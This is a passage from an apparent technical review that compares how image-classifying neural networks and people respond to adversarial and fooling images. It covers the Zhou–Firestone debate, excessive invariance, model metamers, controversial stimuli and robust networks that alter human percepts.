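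Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance between an altered image and the class the network assigns to it if the attack produces visible noise, keeps working when the image changes, and transfers to other systems, and if the network recognises a wide range of ordinary images as well as people do. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, but they attribute this to the limits of eyes and screens, not to the way people recognise objects.

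### How much people agreed

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. They gave the average rate of agreement only for the first experiment. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a critique by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, gives it for all eight experiments. The table compares the two measures.

| Task | People analysed | People counted as agreeing | Mean agreement | Chance |
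|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's first or second label | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, choose one of eight images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
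| Altered digits, nine possible answers | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Three-dimensional objects, two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. None of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the images. A random guesser would average one match, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people who had exactly one.

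Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score on this measure. Someone who picks labels at random has a 1 in 48 chance of matching the network on each image, so the probability of exactly k matches in 48 trials is

P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. The probability of no matches is 36.4% and the probability of exactly one is 37.2%, which leaves 26.4% for two or more. Adding half of the people with one match gives 26.4% + 18.6% = 45%.

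Firestone reviewed the critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, for the journal *eLife*, which published the exchange. The first reviewer, evidently Firestone, argues that this calculation makes the original result more impressive, because readers would probably have assumed a baseline of 50%, and 88% is further above 45%. This is correct, and it shows that people were not choosing at random.

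But the measure rises so quickly that it gives almost no information about how strongly people agree with the network. A person with only a 10% chance of matching the network on each image would be counted as agreeing about 98% of the time, while someone who matched it on every image would be counted as agreeing 100% of the time. Firestone compares the original method to testing a diet by counting how many people lose weight. If 95% of them do, the diet is not useless, but the count doesn't show whether they lost one pound or fifty.

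Agreement also varied greatly between images. In the "What is this?" experiment, it was reliably above chance for 27 of the 48 images. A majority of participants chose the network's label for only one image, which was labelled "chainlink fence" and plainly looks like one. The images helped people rule out many of the labels but seldom pick the network's. For 38 of the images, the most popular answer was not the network's label, which ranked about tenth of the 48 on average. It would have ranked about 24th if people's answers had been unrelated to the network's.

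### When the wrong answers also fit

If people use visible features to rule out labels, they should agree with the network less often when every label fits those features. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the 48 patterned images with four labels each. The network classified one image, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. For this image, one group of 100 people chose among "volcano" and three random labels. Another 100 chose among "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve a bright orange curve.

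Mean agreement across the ten images was 49.8% with random labels and 28.5% with competing labels, compared with 25% for guessing. The second figure is reliably but only slightly above chance. If people either knew the network's label or guessed evenly among the four, they would have known it for about 33% of the images with random labels and 5% with competing ones. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all of these alternatives available, so it must have used something more specific than the features that guided people.

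The reviewers reasonably object that the researchers, who have human eyes, chose wrong answers that seemed to them to fit the images, so it is not surprising that other people agreed. In reply, the researchers accept that the result does not show how people would do with all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and claim only that agreement falls considerably when the wrong answers are not random. This drop undermines the 74% in the first experiment as a measure of how well people identify the network's class, because random labels make the task easier. Labels chosen to fit the images don't give a neutral estimate either, because they make it harder.

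Firestone also points out that the original paper's second experiment had already shown that harder alternatives reduce agreement. But the network's second choice is not necessarily the label that people find most tempting. The network gives its first choice over 99% of the probability, so all the other labels share less than 1%, and the order of such small values may have little to do with what people see.

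A later experiment used 20 images that fool many networks. The researchers selected them from 10,000 evolved images because at least nine of ten networks had given each one the same label, with a median confidence of 92.6%. If these images contain features that any good recognition system would use, people should do better on them. People again agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random labels. When the alternatives were competing labels, agreement was slightly but reliably below chance, although the ten networks rarely disagreed with one another.

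The competing labels in this experiment were better founded, because the researchers chose them from the ImageNet classes guided by labels that twenty other people had suggested for each image. The result therefore shows that people tend to prefer descriptions based on what other people see over the network's label. It is weaker evidence about how often people and networks agree, because the selection of images favoured disagreement. The first author removed images that looked like their class, and the researchers kept only images on which the networks agreed. If they had instead kept images on which most people agreed, the people would have looked consistent and the networks might not have.

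### When the image changes

Nguyen and colleagues published five patterned images for each class, and a network was equally confident about all of them. If the network and people shared an idea of what a tile roof looks like, people should match any of the five tile roof images to its class about equally well. For the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people to choose the images most and least like each class. They then tested one new group on the most similar images and another on the least similar, with the wrong answer options chosen at random.

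People agreed with the network far more often than chance (25%) on the best images and reliably less often than chance on the worst. For "tile roof", one image produced 75% agreement and another about 17%, according to the researchers' reply to the reviews. A score below 25% means that people thought the random labels fit better than the network's. The network's confidence therefore did not depend on whether the image looked like the class to a person.

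Firestone replies that the original paper had predicted a mixture of images that people can and cannot decipher, and that anyone can find bad examples by looking for them. This reply defends the claim that such images tend to contain visible clues, but it doesn't explain why the network responds just as strongly when people find no clues. The network may rely on several cues for each class, only some of which are visible to people.

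How the image was made also matters. In another experiment, 198 people chose among ten labels for four types of image. Their mean agreement with the networks was about 26% for images that had fooled networks trained on ImageNet. For images that had fooled networks trained on handwritten digits, it was 13.5% if the images were patterned and 10.4% if they looked like static. Of these last two figures, only the 13.5% was reliably above the 10% expected from guessing.

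The researchers attribute the 13.5% partly to a habit of answering "0" or "1", which together made up 31% of the answers. When they left out the images with those labels, average agreement fell to 10.2%. But the habit alone can't raise the overall average above 10%. Each digit was the network's label for one image of each type, so someone who always answered "0" would score exactly 10%. The habit also lowers the baseline for the remaining images. The other eight digits received 69% of the answers, or about 8.6% each, so 10.2% is slightly above what chance would give. People seem to have found a small amount of information even in these images.

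In their fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and used gradients to change them until a network, either AlexNet or ResNet-18, was more than 99% confident in a chosen class. People saw three of these images with photographs of the class and chose the image that matched. Their average agreement with the network did not differ from chance, and no single image did reliably better. In the reviews, Firestone accepts this result but suggests that the relevant pattern was too fine for people to see.

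Dujmović and colleagues reject this as a general explanation. They note that a single method can produce both images people can interpret and images they can't, and that networks also make errors when someone visibly changes an object's colour or pose. These are good arguments about the patterned images and about networks in general, but they are less convincing for the static made with gradients. If only a slight change to the random pixels made the network confident, most of what people saw was the original noise, which may have hidden the relevant pattern.

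This could also explain why people did better on the static in the original study, where they scored 29% (chance was 12.5%). Those images came from an evolutionary search, and Zhou and Firestone noticed a small object-like shape near the centre of many of them. An experimenter could test whether the starting noise hides a meaningful pattern by subtracting that noise from the gradient-made images, amplifying what remains, and showing people the result.

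### What each side can still claim

Zhou and Firestone can still claim that many fooling images are not completely meaningless to people. All eight of their experiments show agreement above chance on either measure, and so do several of their critics' experiments. Firestone quotes a letter in which Nguyen concedes that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement. The critics reply that the original paper claimed only that unrecognisable fooling images can exist, and noted that people who know the label can recognise some fooling images. The critics' own results support both points.

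The evidence does not support the stronger statements in the 2019 paper, which described people's agreement with the network as "surprisingly universal". Nearly everyone agreed with the network slightly more often than chance would predict, but in the hardest tasks nearly everyone disagreed with it on most images. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) claims only that people who must choose from the network's labels agree with it more often than chance. On this account, a person can be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available without believing that the picture shows one.

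The critics' case that people and networks differ is strongest where the network can tell labels apart and people cannot. Their comparison of confidence is less useful. In an early version of the critique, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100% and found it far below the network's 99.6%. But a network's confidence depends on the scale of its scores as well as their order. If two labels have scores 2.3 apart, the softmax function gives the higher one about 91%. Doubling both scores raises this to 99% without changing which label ranks first or why. A person's rating has no such scale, so a gap between the two numbers does not measure a difference in perception.

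The critics also conclude that people and current networks categorise objects "in fundamentally different ways". Their experiments alone do not establish this, because the search that produces a fooling image favours whatever is peculiar to the network it targets, and even a second network might not classify the image clearly. The *eLife* reviewers suggested a useful baseline, which was to train two copies of one network on separate sets of photographs and measure how often each gives the other's fooling images the same label. If the copies also agreed only weakly, weak agreement from people would not show a fundamental difference. The critics instead tested images that fool many networks, which answers part of this concern but introduces the selection problem described above.

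### Separating recognition from informed guessing

A later study of sound, *Can You Hear Me Now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2022), used a better control. It tested people on distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program transcribes correctly but that people hear as noise. When people heard the clips once and wrote down the words, they got 0.6% of them right, compared with 97% for undistorted speech. But when they heard each clip forwards and backwards, they picked the forward version as speech 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reversing a clip preserves its length, loudness and range of frequencies, so people could not use these to choose.

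Listeners might still have noticed that natural sounds start sharply and fade slowly, a pattern that reversal flips. Further experiments therefore tested whether people understood the words. Listeners could sometimes complete a familiar phrase or solve a simple sum that they had heard only in distorted speech. People can thus perceive part of a message that they cannot report, so failing to name a fooling image would not prove that they see nothing relevant in it.

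An experiment on images could apply the same principle by giving every option the same superficial features. A researcher would evolve images for "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", then use a program to select sets of four, one per label, with similar colours and curves. People would first describe each image freely, then match the four images to the four labels. If all four images contained an orange curve, people who guessed from it would match one image correctly on average. A higher score would show that people detect something specific to the network's class.

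Networks that were not used to make the images should do the same task, to show how much agreement to expect from a different system. Blurred photographs of the four objects would show how well people do when they only partly recognise something. If people named the volcano before they saw the labels, they would be recognising it in the ordinary sense. If they could match the images to the labels but not name them, they would share some of the network's specific cues without seeing the object. If they did no better than chance, one in four, while the other networks did well, the agreement in the earlier experiments probably came from features too general to identify the class.

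## Images a network cannot tell apart, and images on which networks disagree

A network is too sensitive when a small perturbation changes its answer although people still see the same object. A network can also have the opposite fault and give the same answer to two images in which people see different objects. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this fault excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Every classifier needs some invariance, for example to the direction a cat faces, but it is excessive if the answer also stays the same when the cat is changed into something else.

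### Equal scores for different objects

A network that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 class scores must give the same scores to a vast number of images. This does not show what people would see in those images. An ordinary network discards information at each layer, so nobody can work back from its scores to all the images that share them.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which has as many output values as input values and can be run backwards. Its first 1,000 output values are the ImageNet class scores, and only these determine its classification. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining values of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18,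 a common network of the time. Using a gradient search, the researchers also found pairs of different-looking images to which a conventional network gave nearly equal scores.

The researchers blame the standard loss function, and explain why with an identity from information theory:

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

Here y is the label, x the image, s the class scores and n the ignored values. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is the information the ignored values add about the label once the scores are known. Training increases I(y; s). Once the scores identify the class of every training image, the last term is zero and the network gains nothing by using more of the image, even if the ignored values would identify the class equally well on their own. A classifier trained only on the ignored values did better than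 the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues then added a penalty for any class information in the ignored values. In a network trained on digits with this penalty, exchanging the ignored values changed the handwriting but not the digit. For a harder test, they added one pixel to every training digit, at a position that revealed its class, and left that pixel out of the test digits. A conventional network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 73.8% of the test digits. The invertible network misclassified 57.1% without the penalty and 34.7% with it, which is still very poor for handwritten digits.

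Excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity can be two descriptions of the same error. For example, a network might classify an image as a bus when people see a cat. The network seems too sensitive if the image is compared with a photograph of a cat, because its label has changed while people still see a cat. It seems too invariant if the comparison is with a photograph of a bus, because its label is the same even though people see a different object. The two faults are distinct only when the change from the original image has to be small.

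### When a network resists too much

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) look for small edits that change how people classify an image but not how the network does. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a network that ignores too much still classifies it as a 3.

They argue that training against perturbations can cause this fault. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters a particular image's true class. If the training budget is larger than ε*, the network learns to keep its answer when it should change it. If the budget is smaller, larger changes that leave the class the same may still mislead the network. No single budget avoids both problems, because a norm does not measure what people see. On one ImageNet photograph, a change with a Euclidean length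 of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

To test this on digits, the researchers took each image and searched for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then altered the image to look more like that digit, within a limit on how much it could change. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. Attacks that changed only a few pixels, typically 25, succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. Attacks that could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, succeeded on 21% of digits, and raising the limit to 0.4 increased this to 37%. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of those digits changed class.

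The table covers only images whose class had changed for people, and shows how often networks gave the same new label as people. The analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model is a generative classifier. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image it is given.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
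| Standard | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |

The standard network agreed with people most often under every attack. The 0% figure is the clearest case, because those changes are within the budget the network had learned to resist. Each percentage is based on a few dozen images at most, so small differences between the robust networks mean little.

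One network was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change within a limit of 0.4, but its labels still often differed from people's. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the right answer.

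A limit of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square. The usual limit for robust ImageNet networks is 4/255, about 25 times smaller than 0.4, and changes of that size rarely alter what people see. But in the digit experiments, networks trained with limits below 0.1 already agreed with people less often than the standard network did, so limits that allow changes to an image's class cannot fully explain the lower agreement.

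Tramèr and colleagues propose that the networks rely on "overly-robust" features, which predict the label in the dataset and withstand large perturbations but do not define the class. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this set of digits, although a thinly drawn 8 is still an 8. These features are the opposite of the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, but a network learns both because they predict the label.

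Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust networks were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite work that seems to suggest the opposite, in which it was hard to find two images that people class differently but that produce nearly the same class scores in a robust network. The two findings are compatible, because a network's scores can change while its final answer stays the same.

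### Model metamers

Images that match inside a network provide a broader test of invariance. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of wavelengths that people see as the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Their model metamers match a natural image at one chosen stage of a network. They make and test one as follows:

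1. Record the activity A that a natural image produces at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise and compute its activity A′ at the same stage.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and change the pixels by gradient descent, for 24,000 steps, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Check the match. On three different measures, it must be closer than the matches between a million random pairs of training images, and the network must give both images the same class.
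5. Show the new image to people and ask them to name the object.

In these networks, a match at one stage carries through to every later stage, because each stage receives information only from those before it. If people ignore the same things as the network, they should recognise the metamer of a cat as a cat. This test is much less strict than requiring people to find the metamer indistinguishable from the original photograph.

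Feather and colleagues tested ten vision models, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Speech-recognition networks gave the same result with sounds.

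This test can show where in a network the difference from people arises, whereas an ordinary adversarial example usually shows only that the final answer is wrong. The test also works on networks trained without labels, which did no better at late stages. Networks trained to rely less on texture did no better either, so texture bias does not explain the failure.

Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, though still harder than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Across 26 vision models, the more robust ones had more recognisable metamers, with a correlation of 0.73. But this correlation mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31. With so few networks, a rough calculation puts the true value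 anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6, so the result is consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet shows more clearly that equally robust networks can differ in how far their invariances match those of people. One network smooths its signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other begins with filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain. They resisted adversarial perturbations equally well, but people recognised the first network's metamers far more often, mainly those from its middle stages.

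### Invariances that belong to one network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from standard networks, but did better with those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of the vision models, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were mostly also hard for other networks. Much of the mismatch with human vision is therefore specific to each network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities, since it makes the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

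If one network cannot recognise another's metamers, a person's failure to recognise them is weak evidence that people and networks use fundamentally different methods. People might have peculiar invariances of their own, but finding them would require access to the activity of a person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a recognition system need not have them. This finding is a good reason to keep improving the models, but it does not show that people lack such invariances.

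It is also unclear whether metamers show that a network is too invariant or too sensitive. As with the fooling images made from random pixels, the search may succeed by adding a picture too faint for people to see through the starting noise. The network would then have both faults, since it would be too invariant in treating the metamer like the photograph and too sensitive in treating it differently from the starting noise. This would explain why adversarial training helps and random perturbations do not. It would not explain the difference between the two versions of AlexNet, unless their responses to faint patterns in noise differ in a way that standard attacks do not detect.

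### Searching for human metamers

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) describe in *MAME* how to search for images that people cannot tell apart. The search starts from a photograph and uses people's answers to decide how far to change it. A robust version of ResNet-50 supplies only the directions of change. To find these directions, the researchers measured which of the network's filters tend to be active together in an image, regardless of position, at an early, a middle and a late stage. They extracted the three main patterns of variation at each stage from 1,000 photographs. Each pattern can increase or decrease, which gives 18 directions.

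On each trial, a participant sees the original image and an altered version in random order, for 200 milliseconds each. The participant then sees a third image, identical to one of the first two, and says which one it matches. The program uses the answers to adjust the size of the next change, generating new images during the experiment. It estimates how much an image can change in each direction before a person notices.

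People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early features than to changes in its late ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at low levels of processing. This seems to conflict with the finding that metamers become unrecognisable at late stages because the two experiments test different things. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people see but the network does not respond to, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that the network responds to but people miss. The latter is closer to the fault that small perturbations reveal.

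The comparison between stages also depends on the unit used to measure change. The researchers scaled each direction by how much it varies across photographs, which may not be the right unit for human vision. The search cannot find human metamers outside the 18 directions taken from the network. But it partly overcomes the main obstacle to testing people, because it adapts the images to a person's answers and needs no gradients from their visual system.

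### Images that divide two networks

The methods so far examine one network at a time. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compare networks directly by building images that two of them classify confidently and differently. For networks A and B and classes a and b, they look for an image x with a high value of

c(x) = min{ p_A(a|x), 1 − p_A(b|x), p_B(b|x), 1 − p_B(a|x) }.

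Here p_A(a|x) is the probability that network A gives to class a being present in image x. Suppose A gives 95% to "3" and 5% to "7", while B gives 90% to "7" and 10% to "3". The four terms are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, so the score is 0.90. If B also answered "3", its low probability for "7" would make the score close to zero. The search starts from noise and follows the gradient of a smoothed version of this score. Golan and colleagues accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

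If network A classifies an image as a 3 and network B classifies it as a 7, a person who looks at the image can agree with at most one of them. If the person sees no digit, both networks are wrong. The experimenter does not need to know the answer in advance or assume that a small change preserves the class. The image can therefore be far from any photograph, so the method can test parts of image space that small perturbations never reach.

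The first experiment compared nine models of digit recognition. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. They could rate several digits highly, or none. When two standard networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless, which counts against both. One standard network was trained on many images without digits, but it still detected digits in these images. When a standard network disagreed with a generative model, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model detected.

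ABS predicted people's ratings best over all 820 images. It did better than another generative model and a network trained against Euclidean perturbations, and much better than the standard networks. The researchers checked whether this was because ABS uses a separate network for each digit, but ten separate standard networks matched people no better than one.

The second experiment used 60 people and seven models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. ABS does not scale up to photographs, so the researchers included the Joint Energy Model, which learns both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is. The Joint Energy Model predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by two robust networks. A simple generative model that had done well on digits came last. No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling.

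These rankings depend on the mix of images. Controversial images made up 88% of each set, and on ordinary images some standard networks predicted people's judgments better than either winner did. On the controversial photographs alone, the Joint Energy Model was not reliably better than the robust networks. ABS kept its advantage when the researchers started the search from ordinary digits instead of noise, so starting from noise does not explain its success.

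Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer limit to this success. ABS gave the same label as people to only 14% to 18% of the digits that had changed class under the maximum-norm attacks, far less often than a standard network did. Learning what each digit looks like therefore seems to stop a model from classifying noise as digits, but it does not place the boundary between a 3 and a 5 where people do. Reznik and colleagues have since built controversial images for robust ImageNet networks, using an image generator so that people can usually see an object in them.

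### Images that divide people

If networks and people had similar boundaries between classes, an image on a network's boundary should also make people hesitate or disagree. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated images of digits that either left one network undecided between two classes or made two networks disagree. They used a diffusion model to keep the images close to real handwriting and avoid the meaningless pictures of the earlier experiments. After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, they had 116,715 answers to 19,943 images.

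For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one or both of the two intended digits. Answers differed for more than half of the images, but each image received only about six answers, so one careless answer could look like a difference in perception.

The networks' uncertainty was a poor guide to people's. For one standard design, the correlation between the network's uncertainty and the spread of human answers was 0.08, though it may have been low partly because the researchers had chosen only images near a boundary. The correlation rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers, so the network could learn which images people disagree on, although ordinary training had not taught it this.

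Wei and colleagues tested whether the differences between people were stable with 18 participants in the laboratory. They adapted a network to each person using about 500 answers, then built images designed to make two particular people give different answers. The share of images on which the two people chose different intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than for the original images. But among the images where they did choose different intended digits, the share on which each person gave the predicted answer rose by about 12 points. This is better evidence of lasting individual differences than the disagreement in the large dataset, because careless answers would not follow the prediction. It also means that a model can differ from the average person and still resemble some people.

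### Whether the two faults have one cause

A single cause could produce both faults in a standard network. In the earlier toy case, each image has a visible outline and a faint texture, and an ordinary classifier relies only on the texture. This makes it too sensitive, because a tiny change to the texture reverses its answer, and also too invariant, because replacing the outline has no effect on its answer.

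The digit experiments show that a network can also have one fault without the other. A robust network that counts bright pixels resists small perturbations but still misses the change from a 3 to a 5. On this account, relying on too few features causes the invariance, but it causes sensitivity only if those features are fragile.

Researchers could test this by adding a second cue to the class to every training digit, such as a faint texture for one group of networks and a bold border for another. They would train half of each group with Jacobsen and colleagues' penalty, which pushes a network to use everything in the image that indicates the class. They would then attack all the networks with small perturbations and ask people to name the digits in the networks' metamers.

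Without the penalty, both groups should ignore the digit, but only the networks that learned the faint texture should be easy to fool. If the penalty makes those networks harder to fool and their metamers easier to recognise, relying on too few features contributes to both faults. If the metamers become easier to recognise but the networks remain just as easy to fool, the networks' sensitivity to perturbations has another cause.

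Researchers cannot control the cues in ordinary photographs in this way, but they could measure how far each metamer has moved from its starting noise. A metamer very close to the noise is mainly evidence that the network responds too strongly to faint patterns. If a metamer is far from the noise and people still recognize nothing in it, that is stronger evidence of excessive invariance.

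## Whether networks trained to resist perturbations judge images as people do

Adversarial training removes much of a network's vulnerability to small perturbations. If this vulnerability is the main difference between networks and people, a robust network should judge images much more as people do. If it is only a symptom of some other difference, adversarial training could reduce the vulnerability without changing that difference. Robust networks and people usually agree on ordinary photographs, so distinguishing these possibilities requires images that are less like photographs. A robust network must still classify these images, although its training did not cover them.

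### What a robust network's perturbations look like

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave an early reason to expect adversarially trained networks to resemble people. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people also ignore, so it should push the network towards the features people use. Their mathematical example is like the earlier toy case of an outline and a faint texture, but with many weak features instead of the texture. The strong feature, which corresponds to the outline, matches the label with probability p, and an attacker can make all the weak features point to the wrong class.

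Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this example, a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary inputs classifies at most a fraction pδ/(1 − p) of attacked inputs correctly. If p is 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs classifies at most 19% of attacked inputs correctly. They suggest that people may resemble a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is slightly less accurate as a result. Their reason is that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people ignore.

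The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows what a network responds to, looks like noise in a standard network but follows the edges of objects in a robust one. When the researchers attacked robust networks with perturbation budgets much larger than those used in training, the altered pictures often looked like real examples of another class. The same attack on a standard network produced a noisy version of the original. These were the researchers' own impressions, which they did not test on other people.

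### Changing what people report

Gaziv and colleagues ran that test on 119 people with their nine-way task. They computed perturbations on four versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. One was standard, and the other three were adversarially trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

The standard network's perturbations hardly affected people, but when perturbations of length 30 came from the network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. The size of the change cannot explain this, because random noise of the same length raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

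Another control moved each photograph the same distance towards a randomly chosen photograph of the target class, and this had no effect. A step of 30 covers only about 23% of the typical distance between two photographs, so it leaves a faint trace of the second picture over the first. A step of the same size along the robust network's gradient is far more effective, because it changes the parts of the picture that make people see a different animal.

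The method also worked with other starting images. People chose the target class 51% of the time when the original came from a different collection of animal pictures, 55% when it was an arbitrary photograph, and 70% when it was random noise. For some classes, however, the images made from noise were often unconvincing. The method worked less well, but still clearly, for animals outside the nine categories, such as koalas and lobsters.

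People were still less sensitive than the networks. The perturbation had to be about twice as strong to disrupt human answers as much as those of a second robust network, which had the same design and training as the attacked network but different random starting weights. This may overstate the difference between people and networks in general, because the second network is almost a copy of the first. If a robust network of a different design also needed twice the strength, people would differ from the attacked network no more than that network does.

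Stronger adversarial training did not always make a network more like people. Networks trained with a budget of 3 produced perturbations that disrupted people's judgments much more than those from networks trained with a budget of 1, and slightly more than those from networks trained with a budget of 10. Networks trained against maximum-norm perturbations also produced images that were much less effective at steering people towards a chosen class than those from networks trained against Euclidean perturbations.

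### Fooling people or drawing a new object

Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human perception has "wormholes", meaning that a small change to almost any image can make people see something very different. But if the change turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, a person who answers "cat" is correct.

In a follow-up experiment with perturbations of length 20, the robust network's perturbations disrupted people's judgments about as much at 800 milliseconds of viewing as at 200. This is some evidence that haste was not the cause, since a misperception caused by haste should fade when people can look for longer. Perturbations of this length are also large enough to change what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a change of length 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple.

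In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and co-workers attacked their leading CIFAR-10 network with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and asked people to label the resulting images. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, which would limit human accuracy to about 90%. Their network scored about 74%, which is 26 percentage points below a perfect score but 16 below this estimate of human accuracy. The comparison still favours people, because they were shown images altered specifically to fool the network.

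The evidence therefore suggests that, in many of the images at least, the perturbation redraws the picture rather than fooling the viewer. This weakens the claim that people have a hidden vulnerability, but not the claim that robust networks resemble people. A change this small can produce a recognisable cat only if the network's gradient contains information about what makes something look like a cat to a person. A standard network's gradient contains little information that people can use.

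Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by giving people unlimited time with the picture. They would ask people to name the animal without a list, point to its parts, and say whether the picture shows signs of another animal. People who had been fooled should often correct themselves and name the dog. If the picture really depicts a cat, people should be able to point out its ears and whiskers, and a second group shown only the altered picture should outline those features in the same places.

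### Teaching people with a robust network

A robust network can also make an image look more like its own class. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used this to help people learn unfamiliar categories. They first showed that a robust network's pre-softmax score for the correct class predicts which photographs people find hard to classify. They then altered photographs of 16 kinds of animal to raise this score. When each image was shown for 17 milliseconds, people's accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on images altered by a perturbation of length 20. Three conventional enhancement methods, which adjust properties such as contrast and lighting, did not improve accuracy, although they changed the pictures more.

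In the learning experiments, beginners sorted images into four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. They practised on 128 images and learned the correct answer after each one. The first images were the easiest and had the strongest enhancement. The enhancement halved after each block of 16 trials and disappeared after the sixth block, while harder images were gradually added. The final test used 40 new, unaltered images chosen at random.

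The full method raised test accuracy from 47% to 60% for moths and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy above chance rose by 33% to 72% across the three tasks. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. The table gives the test accuracy of groups that had only part of the method.

| Practice images | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
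| Enhanced, with the enhancement fading | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Unaltered, the same easier selection shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and easiest first | 60% | 47% |

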